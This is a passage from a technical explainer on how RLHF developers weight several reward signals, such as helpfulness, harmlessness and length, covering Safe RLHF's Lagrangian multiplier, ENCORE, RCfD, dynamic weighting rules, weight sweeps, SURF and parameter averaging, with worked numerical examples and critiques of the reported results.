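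For a larger model, team members judged the answers without knowing which policy had written them. The policy with fitted rules avoided disallowed content 97.3% of the time and needless refusals 97.0% of the time, compared with 100% and 84.7% for the policy trained on human safety data. Mu and colleagues expect the method to be harder to apply where quality is difficult to break into explicit rules, as with essays.

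### Letting the weights depend on the prompt

A single set of weights may not suit every prompt, since safety matters more in a question about explosives than in one about algebra. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, which scores each response on 19 qualities. A small gating network takes only the prompt as input and outputs 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1, so all responses to the same prompt are scored with the same weights. The network was trained on ten sets of pairwise comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss.

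Most of the 19 scores rose with length, and no set of non-negative weights could have canceled that effect. So before applying the weights, Wang, Xiong and colleagues replaced each score $r_i$ with $r_i - \lambda_i r_{\text{verbose}}$, choosing $\lambda_i$ so that the adjusted score was uncorrelated with the verbosity score on a reference dataset. The weighted sum can then penalize verbosity even though every weight is non-negative.

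ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model of the same size scored 83.6. ArmoRM gained most on difficult chat and reasoning comparisons, but was less accurate on ordinary chat (96.9% versus 99.4%). These scores don't isolate the effect of the gating network, because ArmoRM also learned from detailed ratings and corrected for response length.

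Li and colleagues test this more directly with a model that scores responses on ten safety rules. A gating network reached 86.0% accuracy on RewardBench's safety tasks, compared with 85.5% for equal weights. The prompts all concerned safety, so gating may help more when prompts are more varied. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) selects relevant rules for each input and also trains policies. Two small Llama models improved on a safety benchmark after PPO on 12,000 prompts, but the benchmark doesn't measure any loss of helpfulness.

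### Weighting rewards by how reliable they seem

*ENCORE* proposes a formula that needs no search or training. Li and colleagues had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on the ten safety rules. For each rule they calculated the entropy of its ratings, $H_k = -\sum_s p_k(s)\log p_k(s)$, where $p_k(s)$ is the share of responses that received rating $s$. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. Rules with higher entropy were worse at identifying the response people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset, −0.96 on another and −0.93 on the two combined. The method therefore sets

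$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

with τ = 2 by default. The resulting reward model reached 88.5% on the safety tasks, 3 points more than equal weights. With a different starting model it reached 83.1%, compared with 77.7% for equal weights and 80.6% for random ones. Most of the first gain came from one task, on questions that a model should decline to answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. Li and colleagues tested only reward models, so we don't know whether policies trained on this reward would behave better.

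The correlation is strong but based on only ten rules, and high entropy need not mean that a rule is unreliable. A rule that gives every preferred response a 1 and every rejected response a 0 is 100% accurate, yet its entropy is as high as a two-valued rating allows. A rule that gives every response a 1 has zero entropy and gets the largest possible weight, although it can't distinguish any two responses. The supporting theorem doesn't show otherwise, because it assumes that a high-entropy rule fails to rate the better response higher.

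Li and colleagues list Mu and colleagues among the users of uniform weights, but Mu and colleagues fitted their weights, as described above. The two methods set weights by different criteria. The entropy formula has no term for how bad a violation is, so a rule against rudeness and a rule against helping with a murder get the same weight if their ratings have the same entropy.

### Aiming for the reward levels of good examples

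Rita and colleagues give the policy a target score on each reward instead of relying on a hand-set weight. Their method, reward calibration from demonstration (RCfD), penalizes the squared distance between a response's score and a demonstration's score on each reward. If the policy can match the demonstration on every reward, all the penalties reach zero together and the weights hardly matter. Otherwise, the weights determine which scores end up further from their targets. Subtracting one score from the other also cancels each reward model's arbitrary constant.

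In an experiment with summaries of Reddit posts, the developers searched for the weighted sum's length coefficient α and chose 0.005, so 200 extra tokens count as much as one preference point.

| Training | Preference score | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations themselves | 4.14 | 40.2 |
| Direct imitation of demonstrations | 0.03 | 43.8 |
| Preference score alone, with β tuned | 3.92 | 136 |
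| Weighted sum, α = 0.005 | 4.68 | 50.2 |
| RCfD with both rewards | 4.23 | 39.4 |

RCfD came very close to the demonstrations on both rewards without a search over α. The policy trained on the weighted sum produced longer summaries with a higher preference score, and a finer search over α might have brought their length closer to the target. The two policies were equally close to the demonstrations overall when a language model rated them on success, factual accuracy, naturalness and verbosity.

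The method needs a demonstration for every training prompt and tends to reproduce the demonstrations' biases. It also penalizes a response for exceeding its target, so if the demonstration has a preference score of 4, responses that score 3 and 5 get the same reward. This helps prevent the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model, but it stops the policy from improving on mediocre demonstrations.

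### Who decides the trade-off

| Method | Who or what settles the trade-off | How the coefficient is found |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2's switching rule | Meta's developers, by tagging prompts and setting the threshold | There is none |
| Tuning by hand | Whoever picks among the trained policies | Trial runs |
| Regression or gating on preferences | The annotators, human or AI | Fit to their choices |
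| Rule-based rewards | The authors of the behavior policy | Fit to the policy's rankings |
| ENCORE | A formula that ignores importance | Entropy of the ratings |
| RCfD | Whoever selects the demonstrations | Equal spread for every reward |

Fitting the weights to preferences can make the value judgment hard to see, because nobody has to state it. The people who assemble the data also influence that judgment. If they double the share of comparisons about dangerous requests, the fitted weights may change even if no annotator changes their mind. Mu and colleagues are more explicit about the judgment. They assume that the relevant stakeholders have already deliberated and agreed on a policy, and their method does not determine what that policy should be.

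A developer who records only the chosen weights loses the value judgment behind them when a reward model or β changes. A safer approach is to record the intended outcome, such as a maximum rate of needless refusals on a fixed set of prompts, and search for new weights whenever the setup changes.

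## Does it help to change the weights during training?

If a developer has specified a target, such as a maximum average harm, the training algorithm can search for the weight that meets it. The algorithm raises the weight on harmlessness while the policy is too harmful and lowers it once the policy is safe enough. Other methods set no limit and shift weight during training towards the rewards that seem to have the most room to improve.

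### A limit in place of a weight

Let $c(x,y)$ be the cost of a response, a score that is higher for more harmful text. The developer wants the most helpful policy whose average cost stays at or below a limit τ:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - \tau \le 0$$

Here $J_R$ is the average helpfulness score and $J_C$ is the size of the violation. The standard way to solve such a problem is to move the constraint into the objective with a multiplier λ ≥ 0, which gives the Lagrangian:

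$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda\, J_C(\pi)$$

Training adjusts the policy to increase $L$ and the multiplier λ to decrease it. If the policy violates the limit, raising λ can lower $L$ without bound, so only policies within the limit are worth choosing. For any given λ, the limit τ only adds a constant to $L$, so the policy trains on $r - \lambda c$, a weighted sum with a weight of 1 on helpfulness and λ on harmlessness.

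The derivative of $L$ with respect to λ is $-J_C$, so a step that lowers $L$ is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\, J_C(\pi))$$

With a step size α of 0.1, an average cost two points above the limit raises the weight by 0.2, and an average half a point below it lowers the weight by 0.05.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this method to a chat model. They updated λ by adding $\alpha\lambda J_C$ to its logarithm, which keeps λ positive but means it changes faster when it is larger. With α = 0.04 and a violation of two points, a λ of 0.5 grows by 4% in one step and a λ of 5 grows by 49%. They also divided the objective by 1 + λ, so the two weights always sum to 1.

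A limit needs a cost score with a meaningful zero, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't provide. Crowdworkers therefore ranked pairs of responses and also labeled each response as safe or harmful across 14 categories. An extra term in the loss pushes the cost above zero for harmful responses and below zero for safe ones. When Dai and colleagues used a plain safety classifier's output as the cost instead, harmlessness improved much less.

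The limit applies only to the average cost. If 95% of responses have a cost of −3 and 5% have a cost of 40, the average is −0.85, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that address this, including HC-RLHF, which replaces the plain average with a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs.

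### Seven fixed weights against an adaptive one

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a Llama model fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions, and ran their procedure for three rounds. From the second round on, they added prompts that researchers had written to provoke the latest model. Crowdworkers judged 53.1% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.5% after the third round. Human judges also rated the final model far more helpful. These results don't isolate the effect of the adaptive weight, because the data, reward models and prompts also changed between rounds.

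A separate experiment compared the adaptive multiplier with fixed weights on cost of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with Alpaca-7B's, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Weights of 0.5 and below favored helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 and above did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Dai and colleagues report that both improved the model less than the adaptive multiplier did. They show the win rates only in a plot.

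This result is harder to interpret than it looks. If the policy can be any probability distribution over responses, and some policy stays strictly below the cost limit, then the best policy within the limit is also the best policy for some fixed weight λ*. This is because the penalized objective is concave and the average cost is linear in the policy's probabilities. The KL penalty makes that policy unique, so a developer who knew λ* could fix it from the start and reach the same policy.

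The three responses from the running example show how a coarse set of fixed weights can hide this. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, β is 0.1, and helpfulness has a weight of 1. The developer wants an average harmlessness of at least 0.6.

| Weight on harmlessness | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
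| 1.05 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A developer who tried only 0.5, 1 and 2 would have to choose 2 and give up nearly all helpfulness. An adaptive multiplier would settle near 1.05 and look much better, although a fixed weight of 1.05 gives the same policy. Averages over thousands of varied prompts change less abruptly with the weight, but the best fixed weight for Alpaca-7B could still lie between two of the seven values.

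Without the KL penalty, knowing λ* isn't enough to determine the best policy. That policy would answer A 40% of the time and B 60%, and λ* would be exactly 1. But at that weight A, B and every mixture of the two have the same total, so training could end at any of them. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, found the same ambiguity when maximizing the lowest of several average rewards. The solution there also corresponds to a fixed weight vector, and in their three-action example that vector leaves two opposite policies tied. Adding a bonus for randomness removed the tie, as a KL penalty does here.

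The KL penalty may also have constrained the fixed runs to different degrees. Their formula, $r - \nu c$ for a weight ν, doesn't divide by 1 + ν as the adaptive method does. If all runs used the same β, the reward at ν = 100 was about 50 times as strong relative to the penalty as it would have been under the adaptive method at the same weight. The factor is only 1 at ν = 1 and 1.5 at ν = 2, so this difference can't explain much of the gap for the moderate weights.

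That leaves two likely explanations for the advantage. The adaptive run may have found a better weight than the seven on the list, or it may have benefited from changing the weight during training, for example by emphasizing safety early and reducing its weight before the policy became overcautious. Dai and colleagues favor the second explanation, but their experiment doesn't separate the two.

### Holding each reward near a threshold

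One reason to change the weights doesn't depend on finding λ*. A reward model's scores stop tracking quality once a policy has pushed them too high, and with several rewards this can happen to each one at a different time. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues studied this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024) by training GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured word overlap with the real next line, and the other measured whether the line had the same intent, such as asking or informing. They averaged several other measures of word quality and variety in place of human ratings.

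Moskovitz and colleagues first trained on each of the two rewards alone, with no KL penalty. In both cases the evaluation score rose with the reward and then fell. They call the reward level at the peak the proxy point. They then fitted a surface to the evaluation scores as a function of both rewards. Its peak lay at different reward levels from the two separate peaks, a shift they attribute to correlation between the rewards. However, the joint peak comes from the fitted surface, and no trained policy had reached it.

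If the thresholds depend on each other, a developer can't find them one reward at a time. A fixed weight also works only for a given length of training, because the policy's reward scores keep rising past the thresholds if training continues.

The remedy is to make each threshold a constraint. In one version, the policy stays as close as possible to the reference policy while every average reward reaches at least its threshold $\theta_i$. The best policy then has the same closed form as for a weighted sum, with a multiplier $\mu_i$ replacing each $w_i/\beta$. The multipliers determine both the exchange rates and the strength of the KL penalty. In another version, each average must equal its threshold, and a multiplier can become negative when a reward overshoots. Training then lowers that reward, which a weighted sum with non-negative weights cannot do. Rita and colleagues' demonstration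 targets have a similar effect on individual responses.

Moskovitz and colleagues report better evaluation scores with their constrained methods. But these methods use evaluation scores to choose the thresholds, so we should expect some improvement in those scores, and human raters might not agree that the outputs are better. Finding the thresholds takes several full training runs, or a search within a single run that repeatedly computes the evaluation score.

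### Weights without a stated limit

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, propose two rules that need no threshold. As reasons for changing the weights, they claim that doing so can reach parts of a Pareto front that fixed weights miss, and they observe that some rewards stop improving long before others.

The first rule uses hypervolume, the volume of reward space that a set of policies dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. After each step, the algorithm tests the current policy and calculates how much volume ΔHV it adds to the best earlier checkpoints. With two rewards and a reference point at zero, a checkpoint at (0.8, 0.5) covers an area of 0.40, and a new one at (0.7, 0.7) adds 0.14. The next step's rewards are then multiplied by

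$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta \mathrm{HV})$$

which is 0.71 in this case and 0.5 if the new checkpoint adds nothing. The factor applies to the whole weighted sum, so the exchange rates never change. In standard GRPO it should have almost no effect at all, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any factor that all responses share.

The second rule does change the balance. Let $\nabla J_i$ be the direction in parameter space that raises reward $i$ fastest. Each step updates the weights by

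$$w_i \leftarrow w_i \exp\left(\frac{\eta}{\mu} \Big\langle \nabla J_i,\; \sum_k \nabla J_k \Big\rangle\right)$$

and rescales them to sum to 1. Here η is the learning rate and μ limits how fast the weights move. The inner product is large when reward $i$ has a steep gradient or when improving it also improves the others. Lu and colleagues derive the rule by asking which weights would most increase the sum of all the rewards after one more step, with a penalty for changing the weights abruptly.

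The paper presents the rule as suitable when no human preferences are available, but the sum in its derivation gives every reward equal weight without first putting them on a common scale. If two perpendicular gradients have lengths 2 and 1, their inner products with their sum are 4 and 1. With η/μ = 0.1, equal weights become 57% and 43% after one step, and 95% and 5% after ten steps if the gradients don't change. If the gradients were equally long, doubling one reward's scale would have the same effect.

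Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on math problems with three pass-or-fail rewards: one for a correct answer, one for a response shorter than the recent average, and one for clarity, which a program checked by looking for step words such as "first" and "second". The baselines used three fixed weight vectors. One weighted the rewards equally, one favored accuracy, and one favored the other two rewards. They trained with GRPO and two simpler algorithms, REINFORCE and RLOO. Each figure below averages the best checkpoints of a run, and the ranges cover the three fixed vectors. The first setup is from the hypervolume experiment and the second is from the gradient experiment.

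| Algorithm | Weights | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Fixed, first setup | 83.2–83.7% | 650–701 | 0.94–0.97 |
| GRPO | Fixed, second setup | 83.0–83.6% | 831–861 | 0.95–0.96 |
| GRPO | Gradient rule, second setup | 83.6% | 650 | 0.98 |
| REINFORCE | Fixed, first setup | 77.8–79.8% | 676–872 | 0.98–0.99 |
| REINFORCE | Fixed, second setup | 75.5–76.4% | 1,336–1,375 | 0.83–0.85 |
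| REINFORCE | Gradient rule, second setup | 80.2% | 1,202 | 0.87 |
| RLOO | Fixed, first setup | 82.0–83.0% | 565–720 | 0.94–0.97 |
| RLOO | Fixed, second setup | 81.5–83.0% | 824–1,100 | 0.91–0.94 |
| RLOO | Gradient rule, second setup | 82.0% | 701 | 0.98 |

Within the second setup, the gradient rule gives clearly shorter responses at similar or better accuracy. But fixed weights in the first setup do about as well with GRPO and RLOO, and with REINFORCE they give much shorter and clearer responses at slightly lower accuracy. The first setup kept the learning rate constant and PPO's clipping on, while the second let the learning rate decay and turned clipping off in practice. Those choices seem to matter at least as much as the weights. (The REINFORCE figures in the first setup flatter every method, since Lu and colleagues ran each configuration three times and reported the fastest to converge.)

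The weight on brevity doesn't explain the shorter responses either. The gradient rule cut it from a third to about 0.2 during training, lower than in any of the fixed weight vectors. This suggests that the responses were shorter because of how the weights changed during training, or by chance.

Under GRPO, the hypervolume rule should have almost no effect, so the differences between runs with and without it give a rough idea of how large chance differences are. With the accuracy-focused weights, accuracy was 85.0% with the rule and 83.2% without it, and the average length was 619 tokens with the rule and 701 without it. With the weights that favor brevity and clarity, the average length was 731 tokens with the rule and 650 without it.

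In further tests, Lu and colleagues compared fixed and changing weights at the same constant learning rate, using other math problems, database code and three other model families. They report that the gradient rule gave the best trade-offs overall. Its gains were limited for two models whose accuracy fell when responses were shorter, so it helped least where the rewards conflicted.

### A replication and its cheaper rival

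*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reran the gradient rule on tool calling with two Qwen2.5 models and compared it with its own rule, which weights each reward in proportion to its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of its scores in the batch divided by their mean). A reward that nearly every response already earns varies little, so it gets less weight. The table gives overall accuracy on a public test of tool calling, with rewards either added before normalizing (GRPO) or normalized before adding (GDPO).

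| Weights | 1.5B, GRPO | 1.5B, GDPO | 3B, GRPO | 3B, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 32.6% | 33.8% | 36.3% | 35.6% |
| Gradient rule | 33.4% | 33.9% | 35.6% | 36.4% |
| Coefficient of variation | 33.5% | 34.0% | 36.4% | 36.6% |

The gradient rule beat equal weights in three of the four comparisons and lost in one, and no difference in any column exceeds about one point. He et al. averaged four evaluations of each trained model, so the averages don't show how much results would vary between training runs. On summaries of Reddit posts, both rules raised the total score under GRPO from 18.2 to about 18.8 out of 20, but the same language model supplied the rewards and judged the summaries.

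The methods differed far more in training time than in results. The gradient rule needs a separate gradient for every reward, which lengthened each training step by 159% to 189%. Lu and colleagues found that it reached its best checkpoints in about 9% fewer steps on average, but this saves far less time than the longer steps add. Using the coefficient of variation lengthened each step by less than 3%.

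The coefficient of variation is itself biased toward rewards with low pass rates. For a pass-or-fail reward with pass rate $p$, it equals $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 1 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.1 at 99%. If a safety check passes 99% of the time and a helpfulness check 50%, safety gets 9% of the weight, even though its rare failures may be what the developer cares about most. He et al. allow for this by letting the developer multiply in fixed priorities, but then the developer has to choose weights again. The coefficient also changes when a constant is added to the scores, which is a problem for reward models whose zero point is arbitrary.

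Work on the same idea continues. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) proposes reweighting the advantages when a reward is close to saturation.

### What changing weights costs

A multiplier adds up past violations, so it reacts late. Suppose the average cost exceeds the limit by 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and then 0 points in successive steps. With α = 0.1, the weight rises by 0.5 in total and peaks just as the policy reaches the limit. The high weight keeps pushing the policy towards caution until enough steps below the limit have brought the weight down, and the cycle can repeat. Dai and colleagues estimate the cost with a moving average, which steadies the estimate but adds more delay.

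Because of such cycles, many convergence proofs cover only the average of the policies produced during training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that nobody can average a large model's parameters this way. It replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost exceeds the limit, so the weight on harm is either zero or a constant. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) instead changes the updates so that the final policy converges.

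The adaptive method also has more settings than the weight it replaces. Safe RLHF needs a limit, a starting multiplier and a step size for the multiplier, and Dai and colleagues changed all three after the first round. They lowered the limit from 0 to −3, in units of a cost model that they retrained each round. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) calls the procedure more complex and less stable than ordinary RLHF. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the method of Moskovitz and colleagues and found that simply clipping the multipliers worked better than bounding them with the original tanh function, which kept them high for too long after the policy had met its constraints.

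Finally, changing the weights during training leaves the finished policy without a stated exchange rate between the rewards. The last value of the multiplier is a poor guide if training stopped in the middle of a cycle. In the idealized training described earlier, each update multiplies a response's probability by the exponential of its current weighted sum. The exponents add up, so using the average of all the weights from the start would give the same result. (A penalty for leaving the reference policy makes recent weights count more.) Real training can depart from this, but a developer can check by recording the weights during an adaptive run, averaging them, and training again with that average fixed. If the second policy is as good, the adaptive run was a way of finding weights, and the developer can report the average as the exchange rate. None of the fixed-weight baselines described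 above used weights averaged from an adaptive run.

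## How are weights swept to produce a range of models, and what does it cost?

Each training run produces one policy, whether the weights are fixed or adaptive. Developers who want to compare finished policies, or to serve users with different priorities, need several policies along the Pareto front. The direct way to get them is a weight sweep.

### Running a sweep

With two rewards, the developer picks weight vectors at regular intervals, such as (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and so on down to (0, 1). The developer trains one policy for each vector, using the same starting model, prompts and β. Each policy then answers the same held-out prompts, and the reward models score the answers, which gives one reward vector per policy. The developer discards the dominated policies and keeps the rest as an estimate of the front.

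If every run reached the best policy for its weights, and all the weights were positive, no policy would dominate another once the KL penalty is subtracted from each reward. A dominated policy therefore suggests that a run didn't reach its best policy or that the scores are noisy. Noise also tends to inflate the scores of the policies that remain, since some of them remain only because they scored high by chance, so it helps to score them again on fresh prompts. When only the rewards are compared, a policy can also score higher by drifting further from the reference policy, so it helps to report its divergence next to its scores.

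The number of runs grows quickly with the number of rewards. If the weights move in steps of $1/k$, choosing a weight vector means dividing $k$ equal shares among $n$ rewards, and the number of ways to do so is

$$\binom{k+n-1}{n-1}$$

| Rewards | Runs with steps of 0.2 | Runs with steps of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 11 |
| 3 | 21 | 66 |
| 4 | 56 | 286 |
| 5 | 126 | 1,001 |

Many of these runs are of little use. Of the 286 weight vectors for four rewards, 202 give at least one reward a weight of zero. A developer who would never ignore safety can skip every vector that gives safety a weight of zero.

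Runs can also share their early training. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, Jiang and colleagues trained one policy with equal weights for 10 epochs, then continued from it with six different sets of weights for 12 epochs each. This took 82 epochs in total, compared with 132 for six separate runs of 22 epochs. Each run used a data-center GPU with 40 GB of memory, although the model had only half a billion parameters and the researchers trained only a small add-on called an adapter.

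### Measuring the result

The usual measure of a sweep's quality is hypervolume, which is an area when there are two rewards. Take a sweep that produced policies at (0.5, 0.7), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.5), with the reference point at zero. We can cut the area into vertical strips, each as tall as the best second reward still available there. The strips have areas of 0.5 × 0.7, 0.1 × 0.6 and 0.1 × 0.5, which add up to 0.46. A second sweep covers a wider range but has a worse middle:

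| Sweep | Policies | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Hypervolume from (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | (0.5, 0.7), (0.6, 0.6), (0.7, 0.5) | 0.46 | 2.86 |
| Wide | (0.1, 1), (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0.1) | 0.35 | 3.35 |

Moving the reference point reverses the ranking, because a distant reference point favors extreme policies. For two of their non-language benchmarks, Jiang and colleagues placed it just beyond the worst value from any compared method. Adding a bad method to such a comparison can therefore change how the others rank.

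Rescaling a reward does not change the ranking if the reference point is rescaled with it, because every hypervolume changes by the same factor. But if a developer multiplies both rewards by ten and leaves the reference point at (−1, −1), the narrow sweep ranks first again.

Hypervolume is a poor measure of how evenly the policies cover the front, so Jiang and colleagues also calculate the coefficient of variation of the gaps between neighboring reward vectors, which is zero when all the gaps are equal. They also report the gap ratio, the largest gap divided by the smallest.

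Both spacing measures depend on the rewards' scales. A sweep with policies at (0, 1), (0.8, 0.8) and (1, 0) is evenly spaced and has a coefficient of zero, while one with policies at (0, 1), (0.5, 0.95) and (1, 0) has a coefficient of 0.36. Multiplying the first reward by ten changes the coefficients to 0.58 and 0.01, so the second sweep becomes the more even one. Jiang and colleagues did not rescale their rewards, so the reward with the wider range mostly determined how even a sweep appeared.

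Policies can also be well spaced but bad. In Deep Sea Treasure, a game in which a submarine trades travel time against the value of the treasure it finds, one method spaced its policies almost perfectly, with a gap ratio of 1.04. However, those policies lay below the front, and their hypervolume was a fifth lower than the best method's.

### Why even weights give uneven models

In the running example at β = 0.1, evenly spaced weights produce policies that cluster at the two ends of the front. The other half of the table would mirror the half shown.

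| Weight on helpfulness | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness | Distance from previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.49 | |
| 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

A full sweep from 0 to 1 has ten gaps. The middle two cover 64% of the total length, and the outer six cover 10%. More than half of the runs would therefore produce policies that users could hardly tell apart.

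This happens because how sharply a policy reacts to its weights depends on the variance of $r_1 - r_2$. On a single prompt, the two penalized objectives move at a speed of exactly this variance divided by β and multiplied by $\sqrt{w^2+(1-w)^2}$, where $w$ is the weight on the first reward. In the example, the speed is 5.4 at a weight of 0.5 and 0.11 at a weight of 0.9, a difference of about fifty times. With many prompts, and a policy that can treat each one separately, the variance is averaged over the prompts. The policy changes most sharply at different weights on different prompts, so a real sweep should be less uneven than this one.

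Unequal reward scales make the problem worse. If helpfulness scores vary eight times as widely as harmlessness scores, the two rewards have equal effective weight when helpfulness has a stated weight of 0.11, so nine of the eleven weights in an evenly spaced grid from 0 to 1 favor helpfulness.

### Re-spacing the weights with SURF

A developer who knew the speed at every weight could integrate it from 0 to $w$ to get the distance traveled along the front, then divide by the total distance to get the fraction covered. The developer could then choose weights that divide the front into equal parts. In practice, knowing the speed requires the trained policies that the sweep is supposed to produce.

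SURF, the method of Jiang and colleagues, alternates between training policies and re-spacing their weights. It starts with evenly spaced weights and trains each policy briefly. It then measures the gaps between neighboring reward vectors, adds them up, and fits a smooth rising curve for the fraction of the front covered at each weight. It reads new weights off this curve at equal fractions and continues training each policy from where it was, with its new weight.

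In the running example, six policies with weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 have gaps of 0.02, 0.23, 0.90, 0.23 and 0.02. Drawing straight lines between the measured points gives new weights of 0, 0.41, 0.47, 0.53, 0.59 and 1, which are already correct to two decimal places. These gaps come from fully trained policies, but in practice they are measured on noisy, half-trained ones, so SURF mixes the new curve with the old one, giving the new one a share of 0.3 in the experiments. The first update in the example would then move the four inner weights only to 0.26, 0.44, 0.56 and 0.74.

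Jiang and colleagues prove that the error in the curve shrinks to a floor proportional to $1/N^2$, where $N$ is the number of gaps. The proof covers two rewards. It assumes that each weight has a single best solution, that this solution changes smoothly as the weight changes, and that training gets close enough to it. With three or more rewards, the front is a surface, so there is no single path along which to measure distance.

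### The Reddit test

For the language-model test, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with PPO on two rewards, one for summary quality and one for faithfulness to the post. They compared SURF with a sweep over six evenly spaced weights, training each policy for the same number of epochs.

| Measure | Even weights | SURF |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume (higher is better) | 3.76 ± 0.31 | 4.03 ± 0.35 |
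| Coefficient of variation | 0.65 ± 0.12 | 0.30 ± 0.17 |
| Gap ratio | 5.89 ± 1.15 | 2.93 ± 5.35 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over ten evaluation batches of 64 prompts each. The 0.27 gain in hypervolume is smaller than the spread between batches, while the improvement in the coefficient of variation is at least twice the spread. The gap ratio is too unstable to be very informative, since one very short gap can make it enormous. The prompts came from the training split. Each weight also had only one training run, so another random seed might give different results.

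SURF probably did space the models more evenly, but it is less clear that it found a better front. Spacing can improve without the front improving, as in a small game about dividing time between fishing and collecting wood, where SURF cut the coefficient of variation from 0.19 to 0.03 but left the hypervolume practically unchanged.

### Optimistic Linear Support

Optimistic Linear Support, an older method, picks each new weight where training could still improve the weighted sum the most. For a given policy, the weighted sum is a straight line as a function of $w$. The best value over all policies is the upper edge of these lines, so between any two points it never lies above the straight line joining them. This limits how high the weighted sum can be at an untested weight between two tested ones.

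Suppose that training at weights of 1 and 0 gives policies at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each scores 1 at its own weight, and both score 0.5 at $w = 0.5$. The best possible value there is 1, so training at 0.5 could gain up to 0.5. Say the new policy lands at (0.8, 0.7), for a weighted sum of 0.75. The weights to consider next are those at which the new policy ties with an old one:

| Next weight | Best value so far | Highest possible value | Possible gain |
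|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

The method next trains a model at a weight of 0.27. It stops when no remaining weight could yield a gain larger than a chosen tolerance, so, unlike with a grid, the developer knows when further runs are not worth their cost.

This guarantee depends on every run finding the best policy for its weights. If a run finds a worse one, the true ceiling is higher than the calculated one, and the method may skip a weight that was worth running. The method also needs each result before it can choose the next weight, whereas the runs of a grid can all go in parallel.

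It does not aim for even spacing either. In Deep Sea Treasure, Jiang and colleagues found that its hypervolume was about twice that of even weights and within 5% of SURF's. But its gap ratio was 26.9, the worst of the five methods. They left it out of the Reddit test because of the compute it requires.

### Averaging the parameters of single-reward models

A much cheaper approach trains one model per reward and creates the intermediate models without further training. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, fine-tune each model from the same starting point and then average their parameters:

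$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ holds the parameters of the model trained on reward $i$, and the coefficients $\lambda_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1. With four rewards, this takes four training runs instead of 286. Each new mixture then needs only to be evaluated, and it is a single model that runs as fast as any other.

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks usually ruins both. It can work here because fine-tuning from a shared start leaves the networks close together. Rame and colleagues assume that each reward of the averaged model is at least as high as the same average of the separate models' rewards, and they test this assumption in their experiments. Even then the result may fall short of the front, as a small example from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, illustrates. A model has two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and the rewards are

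$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2$$

The best models for the separate rewards are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and their midpoint is (2, 0). With equal weights, the weighted sum is −3.50 at the midpoint, −2.86 at the best point on the line between the two models, and −2.60 at the true optimum, (2, −0.6). The second reward is four times as sensitive to $y$ as the first but equally sensitive to $x$, so the optimum combines the two models in different proportions for each parameter, while averaging uses the same proportions for both. If both rewards were equally sensitive in every direction, the line would contain the optimum for every choice of weights.

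### Does averaging match a full sweep?

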